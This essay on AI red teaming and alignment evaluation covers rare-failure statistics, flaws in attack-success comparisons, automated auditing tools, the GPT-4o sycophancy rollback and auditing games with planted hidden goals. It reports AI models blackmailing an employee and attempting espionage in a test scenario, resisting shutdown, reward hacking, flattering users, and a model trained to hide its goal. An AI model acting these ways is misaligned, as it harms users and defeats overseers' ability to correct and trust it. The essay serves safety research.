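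An earlier CISA post, Spring and Bawa's *AI Red Teaming* (November 2024), classed AI red teaming as part of software testing, a broader field that has always had to deal with accidents as well as attacks. Its example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software led to several deaths in the mid-1980s without any attack. The software sometimes carried out operations in the wrong order, a type of fault that is hard to reproduce or trace to particular lines of code.

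This suits failures without an attacker better than cyber red teaming does. But Spring and Bawa make AI sound more like other software than it is. They call all software "fundamentally probabilistic", partly because of Rice's theorem. According to the theorem, no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial behaviour. That limits what anyone can prove about programs, but it does not involve probability.

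A more serious difficulty is knowing what counts as a failure. Everyone agreed that a radiotherapy machine should not kill its patients. But if raters prefer flattering answers, a model that flatters will do well when tested against their ratings, so someone has to question the ratings before testers can recognize the flattery as a failure.

### Imitating an enemy or questioning a plan

Majumdar and colleagues think the purpose of red teaming is this kind of questioning, and they complain that in AI it has narrowed to finding flaws in models. They want red teams involved at seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, what a good result would look like, and what the system must never do. Testing a system that a company has already built comes too late for most of these questions.

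Majumdar and colleagues call this the original purpose of red teaming, but that is doubtful even on their own account of its history. The red pieces in the Prussian war game stood for an enemy. The clearest examples of red teams that question their own side came much later, such as *Ipcha Mistabra* ("the opposite side"), a unit Israeli intelligence set up to challenge prevailing assumptions after failing to foresee the 1973 Yom Kippur War. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) offers a more plausible history, in which military red teams challenged their institutions' assumptions by "thinking like the enemy". On that view, imitating the enemy was a way of questioning the plan, though the history of the term doesn't show which practice works.

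Questioning the plan works better for sycophancy. The plan mistakenly assumes that people prefer the answers that serve them best. A red-teamer who plays a criminal is unlikely to discover this mistake, because criminals want help with their crimes rather than praise. A colleague who asks before training what else the raters might reward has a good chance of thinking of flattery. The team can then test for it without any hacking, by telling the model that they like an argument and seeing whether its assessment of the argument changes.

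Unintended goals call for both approaches. A team can question the reward to work out which other goals would earn it, as with the coding model that might learn to get its changes accepted instead of writing good code. But the team can't tell from the reward which of these goals the finished model has, so they have to test it in situations where the goals lead to different behaviour. If the model hides its goal, testing becomes more like a contest, and experience with real opponents is useful again.

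Majumdar and colleagues give no evidence that teams who ask their questions find more problems than teams who don't. Criticism is also harder to test than an attack. An attack either works or fails, but a devil's advocate can keep raising doubts indefinitely and managers can keep ignoring them, especially if the critics have little independence. Requiring a proof of concept, as hackers do, would help. A red team that doubts the ratings should have to produce two answers, one flattering and one better, and show that the raters choose the flattering one.

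### Nine thousand papers

Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine learning systems, have already tried to defend models against every possible attacker. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many of the proposed defences, described the results in a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, and warned them not to repeat the experience.

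His main example was image classification. A classifier recognised a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After changes too slight for people to notice, it was 99% confident that the photograph showed guacamole. Researchers wrote about 9,000 papers on this problem over ten years and made very little progress.

They had worked under unusually good conditions. Everyone agreed that the goal was to label the picture correctly. Defences were also easy to check, at least in principle, because an attacker can use the same method that trains a classifier. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors, and the attacker adjusts the picture to increase them.

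Carlini showed how badly the checking went in practice. A paper at a leading security conference had presented a defence for a classifier that was right 92% of the time on ordinary pictures. Under the paper's own attack, accuracy rose to about 100%, although an attack should lower it. Carlini changed one character of the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

Carlini expected alignment researchers to have a harder time. Nobody can write a formula that tells whether an answer explains how to build a bomb, and text doesn't allow the tiny, smooth adjustments that make images easy to attack. He could tell within two days whether a defence for images worked, but he doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model. He and three colleagues later developed the point in *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which adds that companies change their models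 without announcing it, so researchers often can't tell which version they have tested.

Carlini also said in the talk that attacks are relevant to people who worry about failures without an attacker, because an adversary gives a good estimate of the worst case. He reasoned that if someone who is trying to make a model deceive its user cannot do it, the model won't do it by chance either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which he co-wrote, had already treated defence against a real attacker as only one of three reasons for studying attacks.

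The reasoning is sound, but its premise is hard to establish. Attacks on the broken defence also seemed to fail until Carlini changed one character. The worst case also matters little for sycophancy, because any user can get flattery by asking for it. Developers need to measure how often users get it in ordinary conversations without asking.

Carlini's main advice was to choose a problem that can be solved without also solving the one his field failed to solve. Developers can follow this advice for sycophancy by aiming for a model that rarely flatters ordinary users, rather than one that nobody could coax into flattery. They have less choice with unintended goals, because a model may act on such a goal only in rare circumstances, and those may be the ones in which it does the most harm.

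## How does finding an attack differ from measuring a tendency?

Red-teamers succeed if they make a model fail once. Measuring a tendency, such as flattering users, requires finding out how often the model does it in conversations like the ones users have. Researchers call a test of what a model tends to do an *alignment evaluation*. It measures a *propensity*, meaning how often the model behaves in a given way under stated conditions.

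| | Red-team attack | Alignment evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can anyone make the model do this? | How often does the model do this in use? |
| Choice of inputs | Whatever seems most likely to cause the failure | A sample that resembles real use |
| What counts as a finding | One success that others can reproduce | A rate, with its margin of error and conditions |
| What a clean result means | These attackers failed, with the time and methods they had | The rate is probably below a limit set by the number of tests |

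Developers will misjudge the risk if they treat a clean result from one kind of test as a clean result from the other. Failed attacks are some evidence about ordinary use, as Carlini argued, but the reverse doesn't hold. A model that doesn't leak a password in ten thousand ordinary conversations could still leak it to an attacker.

Propensities also differ from capabilities in that a stronger propensity is not always better or always worse. Tidler, Prunty and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, expect a model to do well when its propensity lies within an "ideal band". For example, an assistant is sycophantic if it always agrees with users and useless if it never does, since users are often right. An evaluation team therefore has to decide how much agreement is acceptable.

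### A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations

Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 100,000, at random. A developer tests it in 10,000 randomly chosen conversations. The chance that the developer sees no failure at all is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

The clean result still gives the developer a likely upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate were 3 in 10,000, the tests would have had a 95% chance of turning up at least one failure, so the rate is probably lower than that. In general, N clean tests put the rate below about 3/N with 95% confidence. But the limit here is 30 times the true rate. At 100 million conversations a day, the failure happens about 1,000 times a day, while the clean result is compatible with almost 30,000.

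If each attempt has a one-in-100,000 chance of triggering a failure, an attacker who makes a million independent attempts has a 99.995% chance of triggering it at least once.

A model may fail in one conversation in 100,000 because every conversation independently carries the same tiny chance of failure, or because one conversation in 100,000 touches on a subject that makes the model fail every time. Random testing misses the failure equally often in both cases. An attacker can exploit the first kind of failure just by repeating a request. To exploit the second, the attacker has to find the subject first, but the attack then works every time.

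Real models do fail at random when given the same request repeatedly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 undisguised harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, complied with 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, an automated judge scored at least one answer as harmful for 74% of the requests.

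### Spending the same budget differently

A red team should keep looking for new attacks. Once someone has reproduced an attack, repeating it many more times adds almost nothing. The team can learn more by finding out how far the weakness extends, and should report it to the people who can fix it.

An evaluation team doesn't need many conversations to measure the rate of a common behaviour. If a model flatters users in one conversation out of 20, a random sample of 1,000 conversations will typically give an estimate within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate. Ten times as many conversations would narrow the margin to 0.4 points, but few decisions depend on that extra precision. The team would do better to make the conversations more realistic and check that whoever scores them can recognise flattery, because a larger sample doesn't correct for unrealistic conversations or inaccurate scoring.

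The main difficulty in measuring rare failures is sample size. A team has to examine a million conversations to expect even ten examples of a one-in-100,000 failure. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm, since a thousand deleted databases a day would be a disaster, far worse than the embarrassment a company would suffer from as many rude remarks.

The two teams can avoid much of this testing by working together. Suppose a red team discovers that a coding model sometimes deletes a database when a user asks it to free up disk space. The evaluation team tests the model 5,000 times in that situation and sees about 100 deletions, or one in 50. If the usage logs show that one conversation in 2,000 involves such a request, deletions of this kind occur in about 1/50 × 1/2,000, or one in 100,000, conversations. The team has measured this rate with 5,000 tests instead of a million. The overall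 deletion rate may be higher, because the model may also delete databases in situations that the red team didn't think of.

### When can anyone compare attack success rates?

Red teams often report an *attack success rate*, the share of their attacks that worked. It looks like a propensity, and people use it to say that one model is safer than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and four Microsoft colleagues concluded in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many such comparisons have no sound basis.

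The first of two conditions for comparing attack success rates is *conceptual coherence*, which requires both rates to estimate the same kind of quantity. Comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one would fail this condition. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison when they reported that their method of attacking a Llama 2 model succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, against 31% for an established method. They drew 392 answers to each request with their own method and picked out the most harmful, but drew only one answer with the established method. If a single answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 98%.

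The Microsoft team then sent each of 160 supposedly harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times, without any special attack, at a setting that makes answers more random. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 attack methods had scored 88% on this model. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable, but repetition seems to account for much of what sophisticated attacks appear to achieve.

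The second condition is *measurement validity*, meaning that the test measures what its designers intend. Some of the 160 requests were not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity, the Microsoft team judged one to be a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless.

The judge, usually another model, can also distort a comparison. If *a* is the true success rate, the judge will on average report

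measured rate = (share of harmful answers it catches) × *a* + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − *a*)

Suppose attacks on two models actually succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. On the first model, the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The second model looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers.

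This formula causes even more trouble for rare failures. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, a million conversations will produce about 1,000 false alarms and, for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, at most ten correct flags. The measured rate will be about 100 times too high unless someone rereads what the judge flagged. False alarms may also have inflated the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer to 63% of the requests even if the model never complied. The judge can't have been that unreliable on every model, since it flagged answers to only 17.9% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B, but its error rate may have been higher on Llama.

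A red team that wants a single example avoids most of these problems, because a person can read the one conversation in which the attack worked. The Microsoft team therefore exempts red teaming that provides an "existence proof" rather than a count.

### Blackmail at an invented company

The dispute over Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (2025) is largely about whether it was an existence proof or a measurement. The researchers had models play an AI assistant pursuing a goal for a company. In one scenario, the model learned from an email that an employee who might get in its way was having an affair with a colleague. Some models used this to blackmail the employee. In another scenario, the models could commit corporate espionage.

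Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, criticised this study and others like it in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They pointed out that the blackmail story closed off other ways of reaching the objective and put the model under strong pressure. The study therefore showed that models can produce blackmail, but gave little evidence of how prone they are to do so. The share of runs that end in blackmail depends on both the model and the story, and nobody knows how often real work resembles the story.

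The chimpanzee in the title is Nim Chimpsky, whom the psychologist Herbert Terrace tried to teach sign language in the 1970s. Terrace began as an enthusiast, but when he systematically reviewed recordings of Nim's sessions, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues suspect that researchers who write elaborate stories about AI assistants do the same, since they supply both the motive and the opportunity for the behavior.

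Their remedy is a control condition. In some studies, researchers tell a model to complete a task at all costs and also to let itself be shut down, then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. A control could use a harmless conflict, such as telling the model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. If the model wavers in the same way, its resistance to shutdown may reflect conflicting instructions rather than a wish to survive. This is a good test of the cause, but it doesn't make the behaviour harmless, because a model that resists shutdown for either reason is still running.

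Defenders of the blackmail study reply that it was a stress test and that its designers never presented it as normal use. They concede that measuring a tendency requires controls, because anyone can get a model to do almost anything by instructing it to. But a red team is trying to disprove a universal claim, such as "the model always follows its developer's rules", and one counterexample is enough for that, however contrived.

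This is logically right but sets a low bar, because a model that picks its words partly at random could in principle produce almost any text, including blackmail. The example is informative because the blackmail appeared without anyone searching through millions of answers, and because a company might really give a model access to its email. How informative it is depends on how closely a real situation could resemble the story.

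The study's audience was also unlikely to distinguish between whether a behavior can happen and how often it does. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, quoted in Willison (2026), said the point of the exercise was to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". Someone who has never thought about misalignment before may easily mistake a vivid example for a typical one.

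The result also dates quickly. In June 2026, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on prompting models to reason about ethics, reported a rerun of both stories on newer models. Every model clearly refused the espionage. In the blackmail story, the models either refused or reached the limit on the length of their answers while refusing. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public stories. That seems right, since a model that refuses one famous form of blackmail may not refuse others. (Whether models recognise such tests is a separate problem.)

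### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to measure a tendency under realistic conditions is to use real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next answer. Automated graders then looked for 20 types of misbehavior. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same graders on its real conversations to check their forecasts.

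They also compared the replays with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real requests that the company had selected because they had made models misbehave. For types of misbehavior whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. The challenging prompts did so 54% of the time, hardly better than chance.

The replays were less accurate at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's, although they usually did better where the rate had changed substantially. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many.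 They attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the real product.

Replays can also miss rare failures, as any random test can. The researchers estimated that they could expect to detect a new type of misbehavior only if it occurred at a rate of at least about 3 in 100,000, so the one-in-100,000 failure would be too rare. They add that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a million replays. The chance of missing it is again about 90%.

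### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Researchers can learn more from a test than the number of failures. A model that refuses a request may have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of complying or a one-in-a-billion chance, and researchers with access to the model's word probabilities can often tell which. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the request's *elicitation probability*. They found that the highest elicitation probabilities tend to rise in a regular pattern as the number of requests grows.

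Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the pattern Jones and colleagues describe, it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest request in 10,000 would have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸, or one in 60. A developer who had seen no failure in 1,000 requests would therefore expect that, once the model had many more users, one of them would send a request that routinely makes it fail.

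In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values in the test, using the scale on which the pattern is straight:

−log(−log *p*) = *A* + *B* × log *n*

Here *p* is the elicitation probability of the riskiest request expected among *n*, and *A* and *B* come from the data. When 900 requests were used to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information came within a factor of ten of the truth. The method also worked on misaligned choices, such as avoiding a temporary shutdown, across thousands of different instructions telling the model what kind of assistant to be. However, the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks a misaligned answer might not act on it.

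The forecasts assume that future requests resemble the tested ones. Attackers who learn from their failures and users who find new uses for a model both violate this assumption. The method therefore helps when a test has too few requests, but not when it is unrealistic.

Another approach, which statisticians call *importance sampling*, is to make the failure more common and then correct for the change. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled answers from the altered model, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the altered model. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer half the time, and each such answer is 10,000 times less likely to come from the original. The original model's rate is then 0.5/10,000, or one in 20,000, and a few hundred answers are enough to estimate it. Their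 method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than repeatedly sampling the original model, and it worked for sycophancy and made-up facts as well as for harmful requests.

They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to how often the model answers harmfully when millions of people phrase the request in their own ways.

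In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) extended importance sampling to events as rare as one in a billion by retraining the altered model to produce them. For one group of events rarer than one in 10 million, the method needed on average less than an 800th of the computing that simple repetition would take. They used small models and events whose true probability they could establish independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens. Even so, for the rarest events on the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk, which random testing can't do with a practical amount of computing. But the method estimates the risk for a given input, so developers still have to know which inputs their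 users will supply.

### Models that audit models

Few developers could pay people to hold or read so many conversations, so they have automated much of the work. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses three models. An auditor model receives a short scenario description and simulates the user and any software the tested model tries to operate. The tested model responds, and a judge model scores the conversation for traits such as deception. In its first trial, on 14 models with 111 scenario descriptions, Petri found lying, attempts to subvert oversight, and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic has since used it on every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards, and in May 2026 handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, to keep it independent of any AI developer.

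Petri is closer to a red team than to an evaluation, because the auditor can go back and try a different approach if a conversation leads nowhere. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a companion tool for measuring a tendency. A researcher describes one behaviour, and Bloom generates many scenarios around it, plays them out without going back, and reports the share of conversations that a judge scores at least 7 out of 10.

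This share doesn't measure how often users will encounter the behaviour, because Bloom designs its scenarios to bring it out. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they generally don't know how common any behaviour is. Instead, they checked whether Bloom could tell an ordinary model from one that they had secretly instructed to have a quirk. It could for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, and when they read the conversations, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much. So Bloom can detect that one model does something more than another, which is often what a developer needs to know before a release.

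Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) gives a similar warning about its scores for a larger set of 181 scenarios. The absolute numbers depend on how many scenarios give a model the chance to misbehave in a particular way, and that mix is "largely arbitrary". Adding scenarios that invite deception could raise every model's deception score without any change in the models. Lower scores can also mislead. When Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic, several models took less drastic action on their own initiative, apparently because some of them missed the opportunity.

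Comparisons between models are safer than absolute scores only if the auditor's set-up stays the same. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, varied the materials they gave Petri's auditor and measured reward hacking, here meaning the use of an unintended workaround on an impossible programming task. With one pairing of auditor and tested model, giving the auditor some real software to imitate cut the average reward-hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3 on a scale of 1 to 10. With another pairing, giving the auditor records of how the tested model had behaved on a related test raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1.

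The auditor mainly used those records to learn how to elicit the behavior more effectively, rather than to learn the tested model's habits. When Slater and colleagues replaced the records with only a summary of the research paper behind the related test, most of the increase remained. For sycophancy, neither the records nor the summary had a consistent effect.

A red team should prefer the set-up that gives the score of 6.1, because it exposes more of what the model can do. An evaluation team should choose the set-up most like its users' work, even if the score is lower, and use it for every model. It also has to find out how often users set impossible tasks, which no auditor model can measure.

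## Why did testing miss a model that flattered its users?

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

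ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first and shorter of OpenAI's two accounts of the problem. Willison (2025), a software developer, called that account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem, the report that engineers write after an outage. No attacker had caused the flattery, and the update had done well in OpenAI's formal tests.

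### Three changes that looked good separately

The first account attributes the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback. According to the second, the update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users, and fresher data. One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

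An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose training scores each answer as

score = *P* + *k* × *U*

where *P* is the primary reward, *U* is the approval of users, and *k* is the weight of that approval. A user shows the model a weak business plan. A frank answer earns *P* = 8 and *U* = 5, while a flattering one earns *P* = 6 and *U* = 9. The flattering answer wins only if *k* is above 0.5. If *k* starts at zero and three changes each raise it by 0.2, the frank answer stays ahead after any one of them, or any two. With all three, the flattering answer wins by 11.4 to 11.

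OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the account includes no experiment that removes the changes one at a time. Regardless of the details, a developer who tests each change separately can miss their combined effect.

### What OpenAI's tests showed

OpenAI first ran offline tests, which use prepared sets of questions to check a model's personality and skills such as mathematics and coding. The results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The people who tried the update seemed to like it.

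Expert testers at OpenAI also spent time talking to the model, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Staff had discussed the risk for a while, and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The new model's metrics were good, but a few testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI chose to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

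The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it judged the update by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had partly trained the model. Users who rewarded flattery in training would probably reward it again in the test.

### What a red team and a blue team would have made of it

OpenAI uses red teams for its most advanced models and for risky new products. It expected this update to be fairly subtle, so a red team might never have tested it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly looked for direct harm by a malicious user. A red-teamer posing as a fraudster checks whether the model refuses to help, and probably wouldn't report that it also praised the questions.

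A red-teamer who did test for flattery would not have distinguished the new version from the old one just by getting it to flatter, because almost any chatbot will do that on request. The important difference was that the new version flattered people more in ordinary conversations. To discover this, testers had to give both versions the same conversations and compare the answers.

A blue team would have had nothing to raise an alarm about, because a willing user received a friendly answer and perhaps gave it a thumbs-up. OpenAI could have set an alarm for a sudden rise in approval, but real improvements would have triggered it too.

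OpenAI had also done only part of a white team's job. It had decided beforehand what counted as failure for dangerous capabilities and misuse, but it used its tests for misbehavior such as deception mostly to track progress rather than to block a launch. It had not decided how much weight to give testers' doubts. After the rollback, OpenAI promised that behavior problems could block a launch even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.

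### Why flattered users don't complain

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some got a model that endorsed what they had done, and the others got one that disapproved. On a seven-point scale, those with the sycophantic model came away about one point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

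Participants also rated the sycophantic model's answers higher, trusted it more, and were more inclined to come back with similar questions. They often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". People who think they have received fair advice have no reason to report a fault. The person who loses out may be a friend who never gets an apology and doesn't see the conversation.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. The effects on their judgment were larger. People trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI system, but it influenced them just as much. A warm, human-sounding style made no significant difference to their judgment either. A developer who responded to the testers' worries about GPT-4o's tone by correcting only the tone might therefore have left the harm in place.

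The experiments compare a model that approves with one that disapproves, with no neutral adviser, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out a neutral adviser because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The main results also concern people's intentions straight afterwards. It would be useful to know how many had apologised a week later.

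Yet some users did complain about GPT-4o (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025). Most users may still have liked the update. If only one user in 10,000 had objected, a trial with 10,000 people would have produced about one objection, while a release to 500 million would have produced about 50,000. An A/B test reports averages, and a small, unhappy minority barely changes them. But complaints are a poor safeguard against subtler flattery, because people have to notice it first.

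### The step that worked

Expert testers came closest to finding the fault before the launch. They knew how the model was supposed to behave and could notice things that nobody had told them to look for. OpenAI concluded that it should have listened to them more.

That is probably right, but the decision looks easier in hindsight than it was. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. If they feel uneasy about half of all updates, their unease is weak evidence against any one update. Rather than obey or overrule the testers, OpenAI would have done better to ask them what exactly felt off, and then count how often the old and new versions did it.

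### Which test was missing?

Researchers had been publishing sycophancy tests for two years by then. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces them back to work by Perez and colleagues in 2023, who found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. But the tests measure rather different things. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three:

- *Caving in*: the model answers a question correctly, the user objects, and the test counts how often the model switches to a wrong answer.
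- *Echoing*: the user expresses an opinion, for example about politics or philosophy, and the test counts how often the model agrees.
- *Saving face*: the user describes a personal situation, and the test counts how often the model protects the user's self-image when it shouldn't.

A model can pass one of these and fail another. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the answer "You did what's right for you". The model has contradicted the user, so a test for agreement would score this as a good answer, although it only reassures the user. Much of what OpenAI described, such as validating doubts and encouraging impulsive acts, is closest to the third kind, so a test for only the first kind might well have missed it.

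The scores also depend on details of the test. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an older study of ten models found that just asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of their answers on classification tasks. Some of those changes may be reasonable, since people also tend to reconsider when asked that question. Other researchers found that models scored quite differently when the user asked a question instead of making an assertion. Tests usually use another model as the judge, often without anyone checking that people would consider the same answers sycophantic.

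### How common is it?

Cheng and colleagues, who checked their judge against people, measured how often 11 models of GPT-4o's generation endorsed what a user had done or proposed to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, while the models averaged about 87%, 48 points higher. (The abstract's "49% more often than humans" also seems to mean percentage points.) When Reddit users had judged the author of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the author in 51% of cases. They also endorsed the action in 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature.

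Two of these rates exclude answers that didn't clearly take a side. The typical model took a side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. It therefore explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of the harmful statements, which is still bad but far less than half.

More recent figures come from real use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, rising to 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Because relationship questions were common, they accounted for about a third of all the sycophantic conversations. The rate doubled from 9% to 18% when users pushed back. The grader was a Claude model, and staff checked only a small part of its work by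 hand.

Cheng and colleagues counted every endorsement of an action, even a deserved one, while Anthropic's grader looked for excessive agreement and praise. Because the measures differ, the 9% and the 87% don't show that models improved tenfold in between.

Anthropic then trained its next models on generated conversations in which users pressured the model in the ways Anthropic had observed. To test these models, it had them continue real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of this drop came from the new training data, because many other things had changed too.

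The test conversations came from users who had pressed the feedback button, which shares the conversation with the company whether the user gives a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. This partly solves the problem of users who don't complain. A thumbs-up for a flattering answer is misleading when used as a reward, but developers can still find the flattery by reading the conversation.

### When adversarial testers looked for flattery

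In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic's tests covered sycophancy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report, describes thousands of simulated conversations in which Claude-based agents played users. In some of these, models validated the delusions of users who seemed paranoid. Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so most often, typically after first pushing back. The summary attributes some sycophancy to every model, although Anthropic did not remain concerned about it in OpenAI's o3.

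A tester who sent one message and read one answer would have seen the model's pushback and moved on. Red-teamers learn persistence from systems that resist at first, and it was useful here even though the simulated user meant no harm. In a separate part of the exercise, an agent investigated each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time.

The other half of the exercise shows how much the results depend on what testers look for. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, made-up facts and scheming. Four months after the GPT-4o update, sycophancy was not on the list, although OpenAI had by then published its first sycophancy evaluations for GPT-5. OpenAI also warned against treating results from deliberately difficult tests as real-world rates of misbehavior.

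Later that year, Gupta and colleagues used their Bloom tool to turn this kind of finding into a repeatable test. They measured "delusional sycophancy" in 16 models, using three sets of 100 conversations per model. They also scored 40 conversations by hand, covering a range of behaviours, and the best judge model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.86. Building this test and three others took only a few days.

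## Can red and blue teams find a goal that nobody wrote down?

Bloom's developers could build a test for delusional sycophancy in a few days because they knew what they were looking for. Auditors have a harder job when nobody knows whether a model has an unwanted goal or what that goal might be. Anthropic searched Claude Opus 4 for hidden goals and other unwanted tendencies before releasing it. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes the doubt that remains after any such search: "Did our audit catch everything?"

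An *auditing game* can answer this question, at least for traits that somebody planted on purpose. A red team trains a hidden trait into a model, and a blue team that doesn't know the trait tries to discover it. When misalignment occurs naturally, researchers often don't know the true answer, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes. They plant traits so that the red team knows the answer and a referee can check the blue team's report. Auditing games are closer to a security exercise than any other method in alignment research, although the red team doesn't attack anything and instead prepares the model that the blue team examines.

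### Fifty-two biases

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the game that most later ones build on. The red team wanted a model whose hidden goal was to exploit the systematic mistakes of reward models, which stand in for human raters during training. The model was also meant not to reveal that it was doing this.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt this model from Meta's Llama 3.3, following the same three stages. They first trained it on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favouring answers that recommend films, encourage people to vote or add needless decimal places. They then rewarded answers that exploited these biases, but held five back. Finally, they trained the model not to reveal its goal when questioned.

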